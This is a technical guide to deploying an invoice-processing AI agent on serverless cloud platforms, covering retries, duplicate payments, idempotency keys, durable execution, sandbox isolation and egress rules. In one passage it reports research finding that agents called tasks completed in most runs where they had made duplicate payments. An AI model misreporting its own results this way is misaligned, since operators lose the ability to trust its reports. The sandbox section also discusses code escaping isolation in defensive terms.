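| Protection during a run | The trigger prevents simultaneous processing of one message | A 30-second lock, which the runtime renews for up to 5 minutes |
| After a failed run | The message reappears immediately | The message returns to the queue |
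| After a host crash | The message reappears after 10 minutes | The message returns to the queue |
| Attempts in total | 5 | 10 |
| Destination after the last attempt | A second queue whose name ends in `-poison` | The dead-letter queue |

The Storage figure is 24 because the trigger takes 16 messages and fetches another 16 when only 8 are still in progress. At the default setting, the larger service from the previous section, with 66 runs in progress, would therefore need three virtual machines.

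A concurrency limit also protects the systems the agent uses, since 72 agent loops on three machines could exhaust a model quota or overload an old accounting system. Lowering `batchSize` to 1 limits each machine to one message at a time, but Microsoft notes that a function app running on several machines will still process one message on each. Capping the total therefore also requires limiting the number of machines.

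Some events should never be processed at the same time. If a supplier sends an invoice and a credit note for the same order within a minute, two concurrent runs may read the same open balance, and each will calculate from a figure that the other is about to change. Service Bus can process messages with a common label strictly in sequence. Such a group is called a session, which is unrelated to an agent's session. The supplier's identifier is a more practical label than the order number, which isn't known until the model has read the invoice. However, one slow invoice then delays everything else from that supplier.

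Batches, in which one function call receives many messages, suit small and fast operations. In an example from Microsoft (2026), one message in a batch of 50 Service Bus messages fails, and by default all 50 return to the queue, including the 49 that succeeded. The function can avoid this by settling each message separately, for example completing 47, returning two for another attempt and moving a malformed one to the dead-letter queue. Agents gain little from batches, because a function call adds very little time to half a minute of model calls. vikasgupta5 warns that the runtime does not renew locks for batches. Even with the longest lock that Service Bus allows, five minutes, a function that handled invoices one after another at 33 seconds each would finish only nine before the lock expired.

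A nightly agent that reconciles open invoices may still be working when its next run is due. Some schedulers delay the next run and others start it anyway, so the team should find out which kind it has. A lock in the agent's own storage prevents overlap in either case, but it needs to expire in case a crashed run never releases it. Limiting the number of invoices per run also helps, because it spreads a backlog over several runs.

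### Failed messages

Immediate retries are a poor default for an agent. If the purchase order system goes down and each run fails after ten seconds, a Storage queue message uses up its five attempts in less than a minute. The invoice then ends up in `supplier-mail-poison` even though nothing is wrong with it. The `visibilityTimeout` setting adds a pause before the next attempt, but it applies to every queue-triggered function in the app.

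Somebody has to watch the queue of failed messages. Microsoft suggests a second function that logs them or notifies a person. For an agent, that person also needs to know how far each attempt got. An invoice whose processing failed may already have one or two draft payments, and moving the message back to the main queue without checking would start the agent again from the beginning.

### Agents that trigger themselves

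The invoice agent replies to suppliers by email, and some suppliers have automatic replies. An out-of-office message can start another run, which sends another reply and may produce another out-of-office message. Two companies with invoice agents could keep such an exchange going with no person involved. An agent can also trigger itself by saving its summary in the folder it watches, or by updating the database record whose change started it. An unnoticed loop can become expensive overnight.

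The most reliable fix is to keep the agent's input and output in separate places. The agent can send from an address that does not feed its queue, and save files outside the folder it watches. Where they have to share a place, such as a customer record, the agent can mark its writes so that the trigger's filter skips them. These measures do not cover loops that pass through another company's system. For those, code can count the runs per email thread and hand the thread to a person after, say, five in a day. Instructing the model not to answer automatic replies also helps, but it will sometimes fail to recognise one.

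### How a second run can start before the first one ends

Queues usually offer at-least-once delivery, which means they will not lose an event but may deliver it more than once. The queue keeps a message until the function confirms it has finished. If the confirmation never arrives, the queue delivers the message again, because a missing confirmation could mean either that the work failed or that only the confirmation was lost.

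With Service Bus, a run that takes too long has the same effect. The Azure agent runtime allows a run 900 seconds by default, while the functions host stops renewing the message lock after 300. For a slow run, the events are roughly these:

- **0 seconds:** The first run starts and locks the message.
- **300 to 330 seconds:** Renewal stops, the lock expires, and Service Bus delivers the message again. A second run starts without any knowledge of the first.
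- **600 to 660 seconds:** The second lock expires, and a third run starts.
- **Up to 900 seconds:** The first run finishes its work and tries to confirm the message, but its lock is no longer valid, so the confirmation fails.

If every run is this slow, the message is delivered all ten times and then goes to the dead-letter queue. The records would then list the invoice as a failure, even though the agent might have filed ten draft payments for it.

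The problem is old and easy to reproduce. The tutorial *Long execution functions with Service Bus Trigger* (theringe, 2022) reproduces it deliberately with a Python function. The problem is probably uncommon for the invoice agent. The longest sessions in Sreenivasa's data had 19 steps, and even if each waited 6.5 seconds for the model, near the top of the usual range, the total would be about two minutes. A slow tool or an overloaded model service could still push a run past five minutes, and might affect many runs at once.

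The team can either lower the agent's `timeout` to about 240 seconds or, if the agent needs more time, raise `maxAutoLockRenewalDuration` in `host.json` to more than the longest run, for example 20 minutes. Duplicates can still occur with either change, because a lock renewal can fail during a network fault, and a restart of the environment also sends the message back.

Service Bus also has a duplicate detection feature, which discards a second message that enters the queue with the same identifier within a set period, ten minutes by default. This helps if the mailbox function accidentally queues one email twice, provided it derives the identifier from the email. It does not stop Service Bus from redelivering a message that is already in the queue.

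The invoice agent configured earlier uses a Storage queue, where overlap is not a concern, according to Microsoft's documentation. But a failed run still leads to a complete new run, and failed runs are much more common than expired locks.

### How often a restart repeats a payment

Suppose an invoice run has ten steps, each step fails independently 2% of the time, and any failure ends the run. The chance that a run finishes at the first attempt is:

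0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817, or 82%

Suppose also that the agent files the draft payment at step six. The run files the payment and then fails if the first six steps succeed and at least one of the last four does not:

0.98⁶ × (1 − 0.98⁴) ≈ 0.886 × 0.078 ≈ 0.069, or about 7%

Each of these runs has left a draft payment behind, and restarting from the beginning may file a duplicate. Some runs that fail before step six will also file a payment on a later attempt and then fail. With up to five attempts and no safeguards, about 7.8% of invoices get at least two payments, or 15 or 16 of the 200 at the end of the month.

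The assumptions are rough, since real failures tend to come in clusters and many agent programs pass a tool error back to the model instead of ending the run. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out cases where the accounting system files the payment but its response never arrives.

Moving the payment closer to the end reduces the risk and has no downside. If the reply is the only step after the payment, the share of runs that file the payment and then fail falls to 0.98⁹ × 0.02, or 1.7%.

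### Why repeated runs are harder for agents

When an ordinary function runs twice on the same input, it computes the same reference number both times, so the accounting system can recognise the duplicate. An agent may read the total differently on the second run, match the invoice to another order, or ask the supplier a question instead of filing anything. Two runs for one invoice could therefore leave payments of €1,200 and €1,020, which don't look like duplicates.

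*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how restoring an agent from a checkpoint defeats duplicate checks. The agent made a transfer at a simulated bank that rejected requests with a reused reference number. It was then restored to a checkpoint from before the transfer and continued. In all ten trials, the model wrote a new reference number and the bank accepted a second transfer. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. The test was small and used one model, but the mechanism is clear. Setting a model's temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its word choice, would not reliably prevent this, because rounding differences on graphics processors can still change the output.

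The same paper reports complaints about repeated tool calls in all 12 of the agent frameworks and coding assistants it examined, including emails sent twice and repeated charges. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Bug reports do not show how often these failures happen, but they suggest that a framework's own restore feature is not enough for an agent that makes payments.

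Strong models avoid some duplicates on their own. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks with services such as billing, tickets and email, and injected faults into their tool calls. When a service completed a request but its response was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of cases. They avoided duplicates by first checking whether the action had taken effect.

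Checking before resending failed when the original request was still on its way. The models found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original arrived too. This produced duplicates in 56% of cases. When the network delivered a single request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of cases, and checking could not have prevented them because the model never saw an error.

The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had produced a duplicate, so its closing message is poor evidence that an invoice was processed only once. Li's services are simulated, and faults occur far more often than in practice, so the percentages measure how models handle a fault, not how often a company would pay twice.

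### Idempotency keys that come from the event

An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller sends with a request. The receiving service carries out the first request with a given key and returns the original result for any repeat. Li made one change to the simulated services, letting every such action accept a key, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The models attached keys in 98% of cases without being told to.

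Most of the remaining duplicates came from first attempts without a key, and a couple came from a model that invented a new key for its retry. Among 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request, none created a duplicate. It follows that code should create the key, and that it should do so from something that stays the same when the run starts over. The invoice agent has several candidates:

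- **The queue message's identifier**, which Azure passes to the function (Microsoft's Service Bus example reads it as `MessageId`), is the same at every redelivery. It differs if the mailbox function queues one email twice.
- **The email's own identifier** covers that case too, but not a supplier who sends the same invoice again in a new email.
- **The supplier and invoice number** cover a resent invoice as well. However, the model has to read the number from the document, and it may misread it.

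The email's identifier is a good basis for the key. A separate check in code can look for an earlier payment with the same supplier and invoice number, and send any match to a person, since it may be a legitimate correction. The key should also name the action, so that the payment and the reply do not collide:

```
key = sha256("draft-payment|" + email_id)
```

If one invoice can lead to payments against several orders, the order number also belongs in the key, but the amount does not. If the key included the amount, a second run that read €1,020 instead of €1,200 would produce a new key, and the accounting system would accept a second payment. If the key leaves out the amount, a service that follows the convention of the payment company Stripe, as Li describes it, rejects the second request because it has the same key but different details. A person can then see that the two runs produced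 different details for the same invoice.

The program should fill in the email's identifier itself. If the framework passes a tool only the arguments the model wrote, the tool can at least compare the identifier with a list of emails in progress.

### Separating the decision from the action

The invoice agent can read the email, run its code, look up the order and end its loop with a structured decision that contains the order number, the amount and the reply text. The program saves this decision under the email's identifier. After the loop ends, ordinary code files the payment and sends the reply.

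A repeated run first checks for a saved decision. If it finds one, it skips the model and continues with the outstanding actions, so both runs act on the same decision. If two runs overlap, the storage service has to accept only the first decision for each email, which most databases can enforce with a uniqueness rule.

This makes the agent less flexible, as does a plan that the model writes in advance. If the accounting system rejects the payment because the order has closed, the code needs a fixed response, such as handing the case to a person. The lost flexibility matters little for invoices but would matter more for an agent that has to investigate.

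### Checkpoints and replay

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state, usually the conversation and its variables. After a crash, the program loads the latest checkpoint and continues from there. In the worked example, the program therefore no longer repeats the payment at step six after a failure at step eight.

Durable execution often achieves this by replay. After a crash, the platform runs the program again from the top, but returns the saved result for any step already in the recorded history instead of repeating the work. If the environment fails just after the purchase order lookup, for example, the program starts over, passes through the earlier model and tool calls in milliseconds, and resumes new work at the step after the lookup.

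Replay works only if the program makes the same requests in the same order each time, so model replies have to come from the history. If the program called the model again, the new reply might request the supplier's bank details at a point where the history has the result of an order lookup. At best, the platform would notice the mismatch and stop. The current time and random numbers, including randomly generated reference numbers, also have to come from the history.

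The program should also save each model reply before carrying out its tool calls. If a crash destroys an unsaved reply, none of its tool calls have run yet, and calling the model again uses only a few tokens. If the program made a payment before saving the reply and then crashed, the new reply might contain a different payment.

Each model call and each tool call should be its own durable step. Wrapping the whole agent loop in one step gains very little, because a crash at any point repeats the entire loop.

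Even with fine-grained steps, the environment may crash after the accounting system files a payment but before the program saves the result. If this happened in 1% of payment steps, the company would see about two repeated payments among 200 invoices. A key prevents these repeats, so the payment step needs both a history and a key.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured how these safeguards combine. The experiment took 96 saved model responses and replayed them through several versions of an agent runtime while injecting crashes and other faults. The full version works as follows:

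1. It records that it is about to perform an action.
2. It sends the request with a stable key.
3. It records the result.
4. After a crash, it looks up any unfinished action at the receiving service and completes the record.

In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the full version produced no duplicates, while each of three simpler versions produced 117. Xu then switched off only the lookup in step 4. There were still no duplicates, but after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the runtime could not determine whether the action had happened. In that situation, the invoice agent would have created one correct draft payment but could not continue to the reply without help.

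The full version handled about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. On the Windows machine, which wrote to a USB drive, it added a median of 91 milliseconds per action and more than a second in the slowest 5%. This delay would be a serious problem for a busy database but is small for an agent that waits 2.7 seconds for each model reply. The full version also does not mark an action as finished if it cannot save the evidence, which left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when Xu made those writes fail.

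Xu's paper is a single-author preprint that used only 24 test cases and a simulated receiving service, so its exact counts are weak evidence about other systems. But preventing duplicates is logically distinct from knowing what happened, and that distinction would hold elsewhere.

### When the outside service accepts no key

Email is the difficult case in the invoice example. If the mail service times out, the program can search the Sent folder before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes a wrapper that performs this kind of check around every tool call. When Li tested a version of it, the strongest models gained almost nothing because they already checked on their own, and a weaker model improved only slightly.

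Li also proves that checking alone cannot be enough. Suppose a request times out, and the program has no upper limit on how long it can be in transit. The request may be lost, in which case the program has to send it again to finish the job, or it may still be on its way and arrive after the program's last check. The program's observations up to that point are the same in both cases, so any rule that resends a lost request also resends a delayed one and creates a duplicate.

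Waiting before checking helps if the maximum delay is short and known. When simulated requests arrived exactly 90 seconds late, a two-minute wait gave the right result in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait was right in only 84%.

A search that returns out-of-date results can lead to more duplicate actions than having no search at all. In Li's tests, models duplicated 28 to 31% of actions without an idempotency key when they could look them up, but only 13% when they could not. When they had no way to check, they usually asked the human operator.

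Several measures reduce the remaining risk:

- **Use a conditional change where the service offers one.** In Xu's experiment, even the simplest runtime never duplicated an operation that required a record to be in a particular state beforehand. "Move this invoice from *received* to *drafted*" can succeed only once.
- **Turn off automatic retries for actions without keys.** Many client libraries repeat a request after a timeout, and the model never learns of it. In Li's tests, such retries lowered the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%.
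- **Decide in advance which error is worse.** For a payment, the program should record its intention before sending, and leave an uncertain result to a person. For the supplier reply, a second copy is usually a minor embarrassment, so one retry may be reasonable.
- **Include the invoice number in the subject line.** The supplier can then recognise a repeated reply, and a later search can find it.

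Telling the agent to do everything exactly once also helps somewhat. When Li removed that instruction from the task, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, mostly among the weaker models.

### Waiting for a person's reply

Durable execution also handles the earlier case of an agent that asks a supplier for a missing document on Monday and gets it on Thursday. The program records that it is waiting and then ends. When the supplier's email arrives as a new event, code matches it to the waiting run, the platform replays the history, and the agent continues with the document in its conversation. paulyuk describes a durable extension for Microsoft Agent Framework, which was in preview in November 2025, that keeps sessions across crashes and uses no compute while paused for human input.

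The program should match each reply to its request using an identifier it put in that request, for example in the subject line, and should also check the sender's address. A model guessing which open invoice an email belongs to would sometimes attach a document to the wrong one. The program should also set a deadline for the reply, after which the case goes to a person. Since replies can arrive twice, it should accept only the first answer to each question.

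Saved results can go out of date while a run waits. Replay returns Monday's purchase order even if somebody cancelled it on Wednesday, so the program needs to look up the order again, as a new step, before it files the payment. The code may also change during the wait. If a developer adds a step in the middle, the saved history no longer matches the code. Azure's durable functions have a versioning feature, which paulyuk lists as a preview, that lets a waiting run finish under the old code while new runs use the new version.

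Approvals need extra care because a repeated run could use them again. If a manager approves a payment of €1,200, the program should store the approval with the supplier, amount and invoice, and the accounting system should refuse to accept the same approval twice. The agent's own memory is not a safe place to record which approvals have been used because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, going back to an earlier checkpoint restores a used approval without the record of its use.

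## Isolating the agent and the code it writes

In the third stage of an invoice run, the agent processes an outsider's file with Python code that a model has just written. The code may contain a mistake, such as a loop that never ends or a command that empties the wrong folder. The file may also exploit a flaw in the library that opens it. In both cases, the damage depends on what the code can reach. A team controls this by choosing how strong the boundary around the code is, which parts of the agent are inside it, and what network traffic may leave it.

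### How each kind of isolation works

A program can't open a file or send network traffic by itself. It has to make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the kernel they let programs on the same machine share.

A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes with a restricted view of the machine. Kernel features called namespaces show them only their own files, network ports and processes, while another feature, cgroups, caps their processor time and memory. All containers on a machine make their system calls to the same kernel, so a single serious kernel flaw can let code escape its container. *TRENV-X* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a Linux vulnerability from 2017 as an example.

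gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a small set of calls to the host. System calls take longer this way, so a job that opens thousands of small files slows down noticeably, while one that mostly calculates does not.

A microVM has its own complete kernel. The processor's hardware keeps the microVM's memory separate from that of other virtual machines, and a small program on the host, such as Firecracker, supplies a simplified disk and network card. Code that takes over the kernel inside still controls only that one machine. Huang and colleagues point out that the host also runs each microVM as a process under namespaces and cgroups, which can provide a second barrier.

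An isolate is a separate memory area inside one running JavaScript engine. Cloudflare Workers uses isolates to run many customers' code without starting a new process for each. The engine's code is the main barrier between customers. Providers usually add defences around the process, partly because code in a shared process can sometimes infer another customer's data from tiny timing differences.

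WebAssembly is a compact instruction format. Its runtime confines each program to a fixed memory area and lets it call only the functions that the host provides. Akamai's *An AI agent sandbox for agents that write and run code* describes a product that runs the agent in a WebAssembly sandbox and runs the code the agent writes in a restricted JavaScript or Python runtime inside that sandbox.

| Kind | Shared with neighbours | What code must break to get out | Start-up | Extra memory | Compatibility |
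|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Host kernel | The host kernel | Milliseconds to over a second | Very little | Nearly all Linux programs |
| gVisor | Host kernel, behind gVisor's own | gVisor's kernel, then usually the host's | Close to a container's | Some, for gVisor's kernel | Most Linux programs |
| MicroVM | Virtualisation software and hardware | The virtualisation software or the processor's protections | Tens of milliseconds from a snapshot, longer without | A kernel and a file cache each | Nearly all Linux programs |
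| Isolate | One process | The JavaScript engine | Milliseconds | A few megabytes | JavaScript and WebAssembly |
| WebAssembly | The runtime, often in one process | The runtime or a function the host provides | Milliseconds | Little beyond the program's own | Programs compiled for WebAssembly |

A plain container is adequate against a model's mistakes but a weak choice for files from strangers, because it shares the host's Linux kernel, which is large and in which researchers regularly find flaws. A microVM is the safest default for the invoice agent. It also runs the usual Python libraries unchanged, whereas WebAssembly would require porting the compiled code in many of the libraries that read PDFs and spreadsheets.

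### What isolation costs in time and memory

Setting up a container from scratch can be slow. Huang and colleagues measured 80 milliseconds to 10 seconds for its private network, 10 to 800 milliseconds for its file system, and 30 to 400 milliseconds for its resource limits. Loading the language runtime and libraries took more than 300 milliseconds. These times grow when a machine starts many containers at once.

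The TrEnv-X system avoids most of this work by reusing sandboxes. When a function finishes, it ends the function's processes, deletes the files they changed and keeps the empty sandbox for the next function of any type. It then attaches a saved memory image of that next function. Several servers read one shared copy of the image, and a function gets a private copy of a memory page only when it writes to that page. One encryption function started within 15 milliseconds in 99% of cases, compared with 1.7 seconds for a conventional start.

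Snapshots bring microVMs close to this speed. The research systems FaaSnap and REAP restore Firecracker microVMs from saved images. At the same 99% mark, they took 49 and 90 milliseconds, respectively, to start a function that TrEnv-X started in a container in 13. Huang and colleagues gave both systems a pool of ready-made networks beforehand, because building these could otherwise take up to 600 milliseconds. If the provider does this preparation, a separate kernel adds tens of milliseconds, which is negligible next to a 2.7-second model call.

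Memory is the larger overhead. Each microVM caches the files it has read, and the host may cache the same files again. For an agent that summarises blogs in a browser, the two caches took about 500 megabytes each. TrEnv-X lets microVMs share one read-only copy of common files. Huang and colleagues compared it with E2B, a platform that runs model-written code in microVMs, by running 200 agents on 20 processor cores. The agents replayed recorded model answers with the original delays, so both systems did the same work. TrEnv-X used 10 to 61% less memory at peak than E2B, with the smallest savings for agents that read few files.

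Of the six agents in that study, the one most like the invoice agent splits and summarises a document. It used 199 megabytes, while the three that worked with a browser used more than a gigabyte each. The study also estimates that compute made up as much as 42% of the total cost for some agents, so Sreenivasa's figure of a few per cent probably applies only to light agents.

Some of TrEnv-X's savings weaken isolation. Letting about ten agents share one browser shortened the slowest runs by up to 58%, but cookies can leak between them, so Huang and colleagues limit browser sharing to agents without sensitive data. Restored copies also share one memory layout, which removes the randomisation that makes memory flaws harder to exploit. TrEnv-X needs a modified Linux kernel and, for its best results, experimental shared-memory hardware. Customers can't choose TrEnv-X as a setting, but they can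 ask a provider what its environments share.

Start-up takes longer when it includes the application. In *SpecBox*, Zhang, Wo and colleagues (2026) started 32 tool environments, each in a Docker container. Most took 2 to 4 seconds to start and the heaviest took about 20, because each had to prepare its files, launch a tool server and establish an MCP connection.

SpecBox hides this delay by starting a sandbox before the model finishes writing the tool call. As the model writes, one component checks the text for at least two of a tool's keywords, and another compares the text with descriptions of what each tool is for. Either component can start a sandbox. SpecBox also uses a record of past runs to predict the next tool, and prepares at most one sandbox per step from these predictions. It doesn't execute anything with outside effects until the model makes the call.

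Zhang and colleagues replayed 200 tool-using sessions on a 16-core server. They compared SpecBox with a system that starts sandboxes on demand and one that keeps them all running. At the highest load, the slowest 1% of sessions took at least 88.7 seconds with SpecBox and at least 257.2 seconds with the on-demand system. Peak memory was 49.4 GiB with SpecBox, 40.4 GiB with the on-demand system and 80.6 GiB with all sandboxes running. The paper claims that SpecBox uses 45.9% less memory than keeping all sandboxes running, but the reduction calculated from its peak figures is 38.7%.

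Part of SpecBox's speed comes from a cache that reuses an earlier result if a new request to the same tool is similar enough. This is risky for purchase orders, since requests for orders 10482 and 10483 are almost identical as text. The study excludes sandbox escapes and malicious agents, so its results cover only speed.

The invoice agent has little need for prediction because nearly every run uses the same Python sandbox. A pool of ready sandboxes is enough, and Microsoft's *Use session pools in Azure Container Apps* gives an allocation time of under a second. Even a three-second cold start would add only 9% to a 33-second run, and nobody is waiting for the run to finish.

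### What goes inside the sandbox

What the team puts inside the boundary matters more than which boundary it chooses. AgentCore Runtime puts the whole agent in one microVM, including the loop, the tools and any code the agent chooses to run there. The Azure Functions runtime keeps the loop and the custom tools in the function app and sends only generated Python to a separate Azure Container Apps dynamic session. According to Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps*, that session has a Hyper-V boundary, Microsoft's form of hardware virtualisation.

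The supplier's attachment takes a different path in each:

| Stage | AgentCore Runtime | Azure Functions runtime |
|---|---|---|
| The attachment arrives | The agent saves it in its own microVM | The function app receives it and uploads a copy to a session |
| The model writes Python | The agent runs the code in the same microVM | The function app sends the code to the session |
| The code runs | It can read the attachment, the agent's files and the agent's credentials | It can read the attachment and anything else in the session |
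| The code finishes | The result is already inside the agent's environment | The session returns the output to the function app |
| The run ends | AWS terminates the microVM and clears its memory once the session stops | Azure deletes the session after an idle period |

Suppose the attachment exploits a flaw in a PDF library and takes control of the Python process. On AgentCore, it could probably control the agent too, by altering the program that runs the loop or changing the total before the next model call. File permissions would not stop it on AgentCore's persistent file systems. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* explains that the system stores permissions but does not enforce them, because the agent is the only user in the microVM. The attachment cannot reach other suppliers' runs if each has its own session.

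On Azure, the same attachment would control a session that contains one invoice and some Python libraries. It could not read the conversation or call the accounting system, but it could still return a false total, so the function app has to treat the output as untrusted.

The function app is the weaker part of the Azure design. Runs for several suppliers may share one of its environments, and custom tools run there too. If a developer adds a custom tool that opens the PDF to extract its text, the function app processes the attachment directly, without the sandbox's protection. Every library that parses the file should run in the sandboxed session.

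The attachment also has to get into the session without passing through the model. A one-megabyte PDF becomes about 1.3 million characters when written out as text, far too many to put in a prompt. The runtime's built-in `execute_python` tool accepts code. To supply the file as well, a team can write a custom tool that takes the model's code, uploads the attachment through the session pool's interface, runs the code there and returns the output. The model never handles the file's contents, and the team controls which session the code uses. Uploads can be up to 128 MB, and each execution can last up to 220 seconds. Setting `dynamic_sessions_code_interpreter: false` in the agent file disables the built-in tool, so the agent can run code only through the custom one.

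AWS customers can also run the agent and its code separately. *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* describes a sandbox for generated code, which accepts files of up to 100 MB directly and up to 5 GB through Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service. An agent on AgentCore Runtime that sends its Python there has one boundary between suppliers and another between the agent and the code. This is the safest of the three arrangements, but each run needs two environments. It suits the invoice agent because the agent can file payments, while its generated code only needs to read a document.

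### Files and variables that persist

Persistence is useful within a run because the model can load a spreadsheet in one call and correct a mistake in the next without starting over. Between runs, however, persistence can expose one supplier's data to another supplier's code.

If a request carries the identifier of an existing session, Azure sends it to that session, with its files and variables. Otherwise, Azure allocates a fresh session. Microsoft warns that anyone using a session can access everything in it, including files and environment variables, and recommends long, random identifiers. A team should generate a new identifier for every attempt at an invoice, so that a retry does not inherit files from an attempt that may have failed halfway. The idempotency key for the payment still has to stay the same across attempts.

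The idle period can be between 300 and 3,600 seconds, and each request restarts it. If the agent returns after a longer pause, it gets an empty session, and code that relies on an earlier variable fails. The program should therefore keep the original attachment elsewhere and upload it again when needed.

A pool allows at most 600 sessions at once. The service with two emails a second would fill it even at the shortest idle period of 300 seconds, since 2 × 300 = 600 before counting the time the code runs. The custom tool should delete each session once the run has finished using it.

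The built-in tool uses a fresh sandbox for runs without a session identifier. Teams that rely on this should check whether two calls in the same run can still access each other's files.

Other services keep more state. Cloudflare's Sandboxes each have a name, sleep when idle and wake at the next request. A code context inside a Sandbox preserves variables between calls. Azure has a newer service, also called Sandboxes, which InfoQ (2026) reports can suspend an environment and later restore its full memory and disk. Microsoft's *Dynamic Sessions and Sandboxes* recommends the older dynamic sessions to customers who want isolated execution without managing individual machines, so they fit the invoice agent better. Akamai's agents stop after each step, which takes about a minute in the current technical preview, and keep what they need in a key-value store.

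An infection can persist in a sandbox that keeps its state between runs. If the team gave each supplier a permanent sandbox, one malicious attachment could affect how the agent processes every later invoice from that supplier. A snapshot is safer to reuse if the team takes it after installing the libraries and before opening the first outside file.

### Egress as a separate control

A sandbox can isolate code from other workloads and still let it send data to any server on the internet. Outbound network traffic, known as egress, therefore needs its own rules. A platform can allow all of it, restrict it to certain destinations, route it through the customer's private network, or block it.

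| Service | Choices for outbound traffic |
|---|---|
| Azure dynamic sessions | Denied by default, or open for the whole pool |
| Azure Sandboxes | A policy for each group of sandboxes |
| Akamai Agent Sandbox | Denied by default, except for services the developer chooses |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | Rules for individual hosts, in a proxy outside the sandbox |
| AgentCore Code Interpreter | Limited access to AWS services, open, or through a private network |
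| AgentCore Runtime | Open, or through a private network |

Akamai and Azure have the clearest default for generated code. Azure's setting is rather coarse, because giving a pool access to one outside service means opening its sessions to the whole internet. An agent that needs sessions both with and without internet access should use two pools.

Cloudflare's proxy can inspect or change a request before forwarding it. It can also add a password or token at that point, so the code in the sandbox never holds those credentials. Cloudflare's example defines a rule for one host, so a team that copies it should check what happens to requests for every other host.

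The name of an isolation mode is an unreliable guide to the traffic it allows. In 2026, a mode that its provider had presented as isolated turned out to allow some outbound traffic. AWS's *Resource management* currently describes the Code Interpreter's Sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access to AWS services", including S3 for data operations. Alchemy's *AWS.BedrockAgentCore reference*, the documentation of a third-party deployment tool, labels the same mode "no network egress". A developer who read only that label would expect a stricter boundary than AWS promises.

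The Code Interpreter's two other modes are Public, which allows internet access, and VPC, which uses a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer configures in AWS. VPC mode can be the strictest of the three, but with a route to the internet and a rule that permits all outbound connections, it allows much the same traffic as Public mode. For the invoice code, the team can leave out the internet route and allow connections only to destinations the service itself requires. If the code has to fetch files from S3, the policy for that connection should name the storage buckets it can reach, as AWS recommends for agents on AgentCore Runtime.

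Outbound network access is another reason to separate the generated code from the agent. The agent loop has to reach the model, the mail connector and the accounting system, and code running in the same microVM generally has the same access. Classmethod's *AgentCore Runtime VPC Mode Network Requirements Summary* lists public and VPC as the runtime's only network modes, so even a carefully restricted agent needs some destinations open. The invoice code needs no network access if it runs in its own sandbox, because the program delivers the attachment and collects the result.

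Denying egress prevents the code from downloading missing packages. Azure's Python sessions include NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn, and a short script can list the rest. The team should name the relevant packages in the agent's instructions, or the model may spend several calls trying to install a PDF library. If the agent needs a package that Azure doesn't supply, the team can build a custom container that includes it.

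### What the provider and the customer each have to do

Providers take responsibility for the boundary but not for what happens inside it. AWS divides the work on AgentCore Runtime as follows:

| Task | Responsible |
|---|---|
| Keeping microVMs apart and patching their operating system | AWS |
| Patching Python | AWS if the customer uploads only code, the customer if it supplies a container |
| Updating the agent's own libraries | Customer |
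| Deciding which user or invoice gets which session | Customer |
| Setting network rules | Customer |
| Securing the code that runs in a session | Customer |

Customers can easily overlook the fourth task. AWS isolates sessions, but it does not check whether a session belongs to the user or invoice in a request. If a bug in the mailbox function sends every email with the same identifier, all suppliers share a microVM even though AWS's isolation is working as designed. Azure also leaves this check to the application. A valid access token for a pool can open any session in it, so only the function app should hold one.

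Automatic patches close known flaws, but they can break code that relied on the old behaviour. AWS suggests a container for customers who can't accept that risk, who must then rebuild it regularly. If an invoice agent works without trouble for a year, its container may well go without a rebuild, leaving the agent to open strangers' PDFs with a year-old library. For code that customers upload directly, AWS stops patching a Python version once its official support ends.

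A customer can't repair a flaw in Hyper-V or Firecracker but can limit the consequences. Microsoft advises customers to assume that untrusted code is malicious and has full access to its container. For the invoice agent, this means uploading only one attachment to the container. The supplier list and earlier invoices should stay in systems that only the program can query.

### Testing the boundary

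An operator can check most of the customer's part with harmless tests in a staging environment:

1. **Look for leftovers.** A test run writes a marker file and sets a variable, and a second run with another supplier's invoice looks for both. It should find neither. The operator should repeat the test with two runs at the same time and with a retry of the same invoice.
2. **Try to reach a server that the team owns.** The request from the sandbox should fail. The same request from a machine with network access should succeed, because otherwise the failure may only mean that the address was wrong. The server's own log is better evidence than the error message in the sandbox. Where the platform permits some destinations, the operator should also check one that is on the list and one that is not.
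3. **Plant dummy secrets.** The operator puts a made-up password in the function app's settings and has the generated code list every setting and file it can read. In the Azure design, the password should not appear. If the code shares a microVM with the agent, it probably will, and the team learns how much that design exposes.
4. **Run an endless loop.** Azure should stop it after 220 seconds. The agent should then report a failure and not start the same code again and again.
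5. **Call the session pool from an unauthorised account.** Azure should reject any identity without the required role.

Running a test both with and without isolation makes its results easier to interpret. Microsoft has published a sample travel agent that can run the same tools either in a dynamic session or locally. If a test gives the same result in both modes, it is probably not testing the sandbox.

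Automatic checks can catch later changes. AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* describes a ready-made rule that marks a custom Code Interpreter as non-compliant if it uses Public or Sandbox mode. The rule runs when the configuration changes, but only in some regions. It checks the selected mode, not the traffic, so a VPC with an open internet route would still pass.

Network logs fill that gap. The sample design in AWS's *Network architecture* records accepted and rejected connections, keeps the records for 30 days and adds a firewall for domain name lookups. On Azure, code interpreter sessions don't send their logs to Log Analytics, Microsoft's log service, so the function app has to record the code it sent, the session identifier and the output. Otherwise nobody can reconstruct what ran on a particular invoice.

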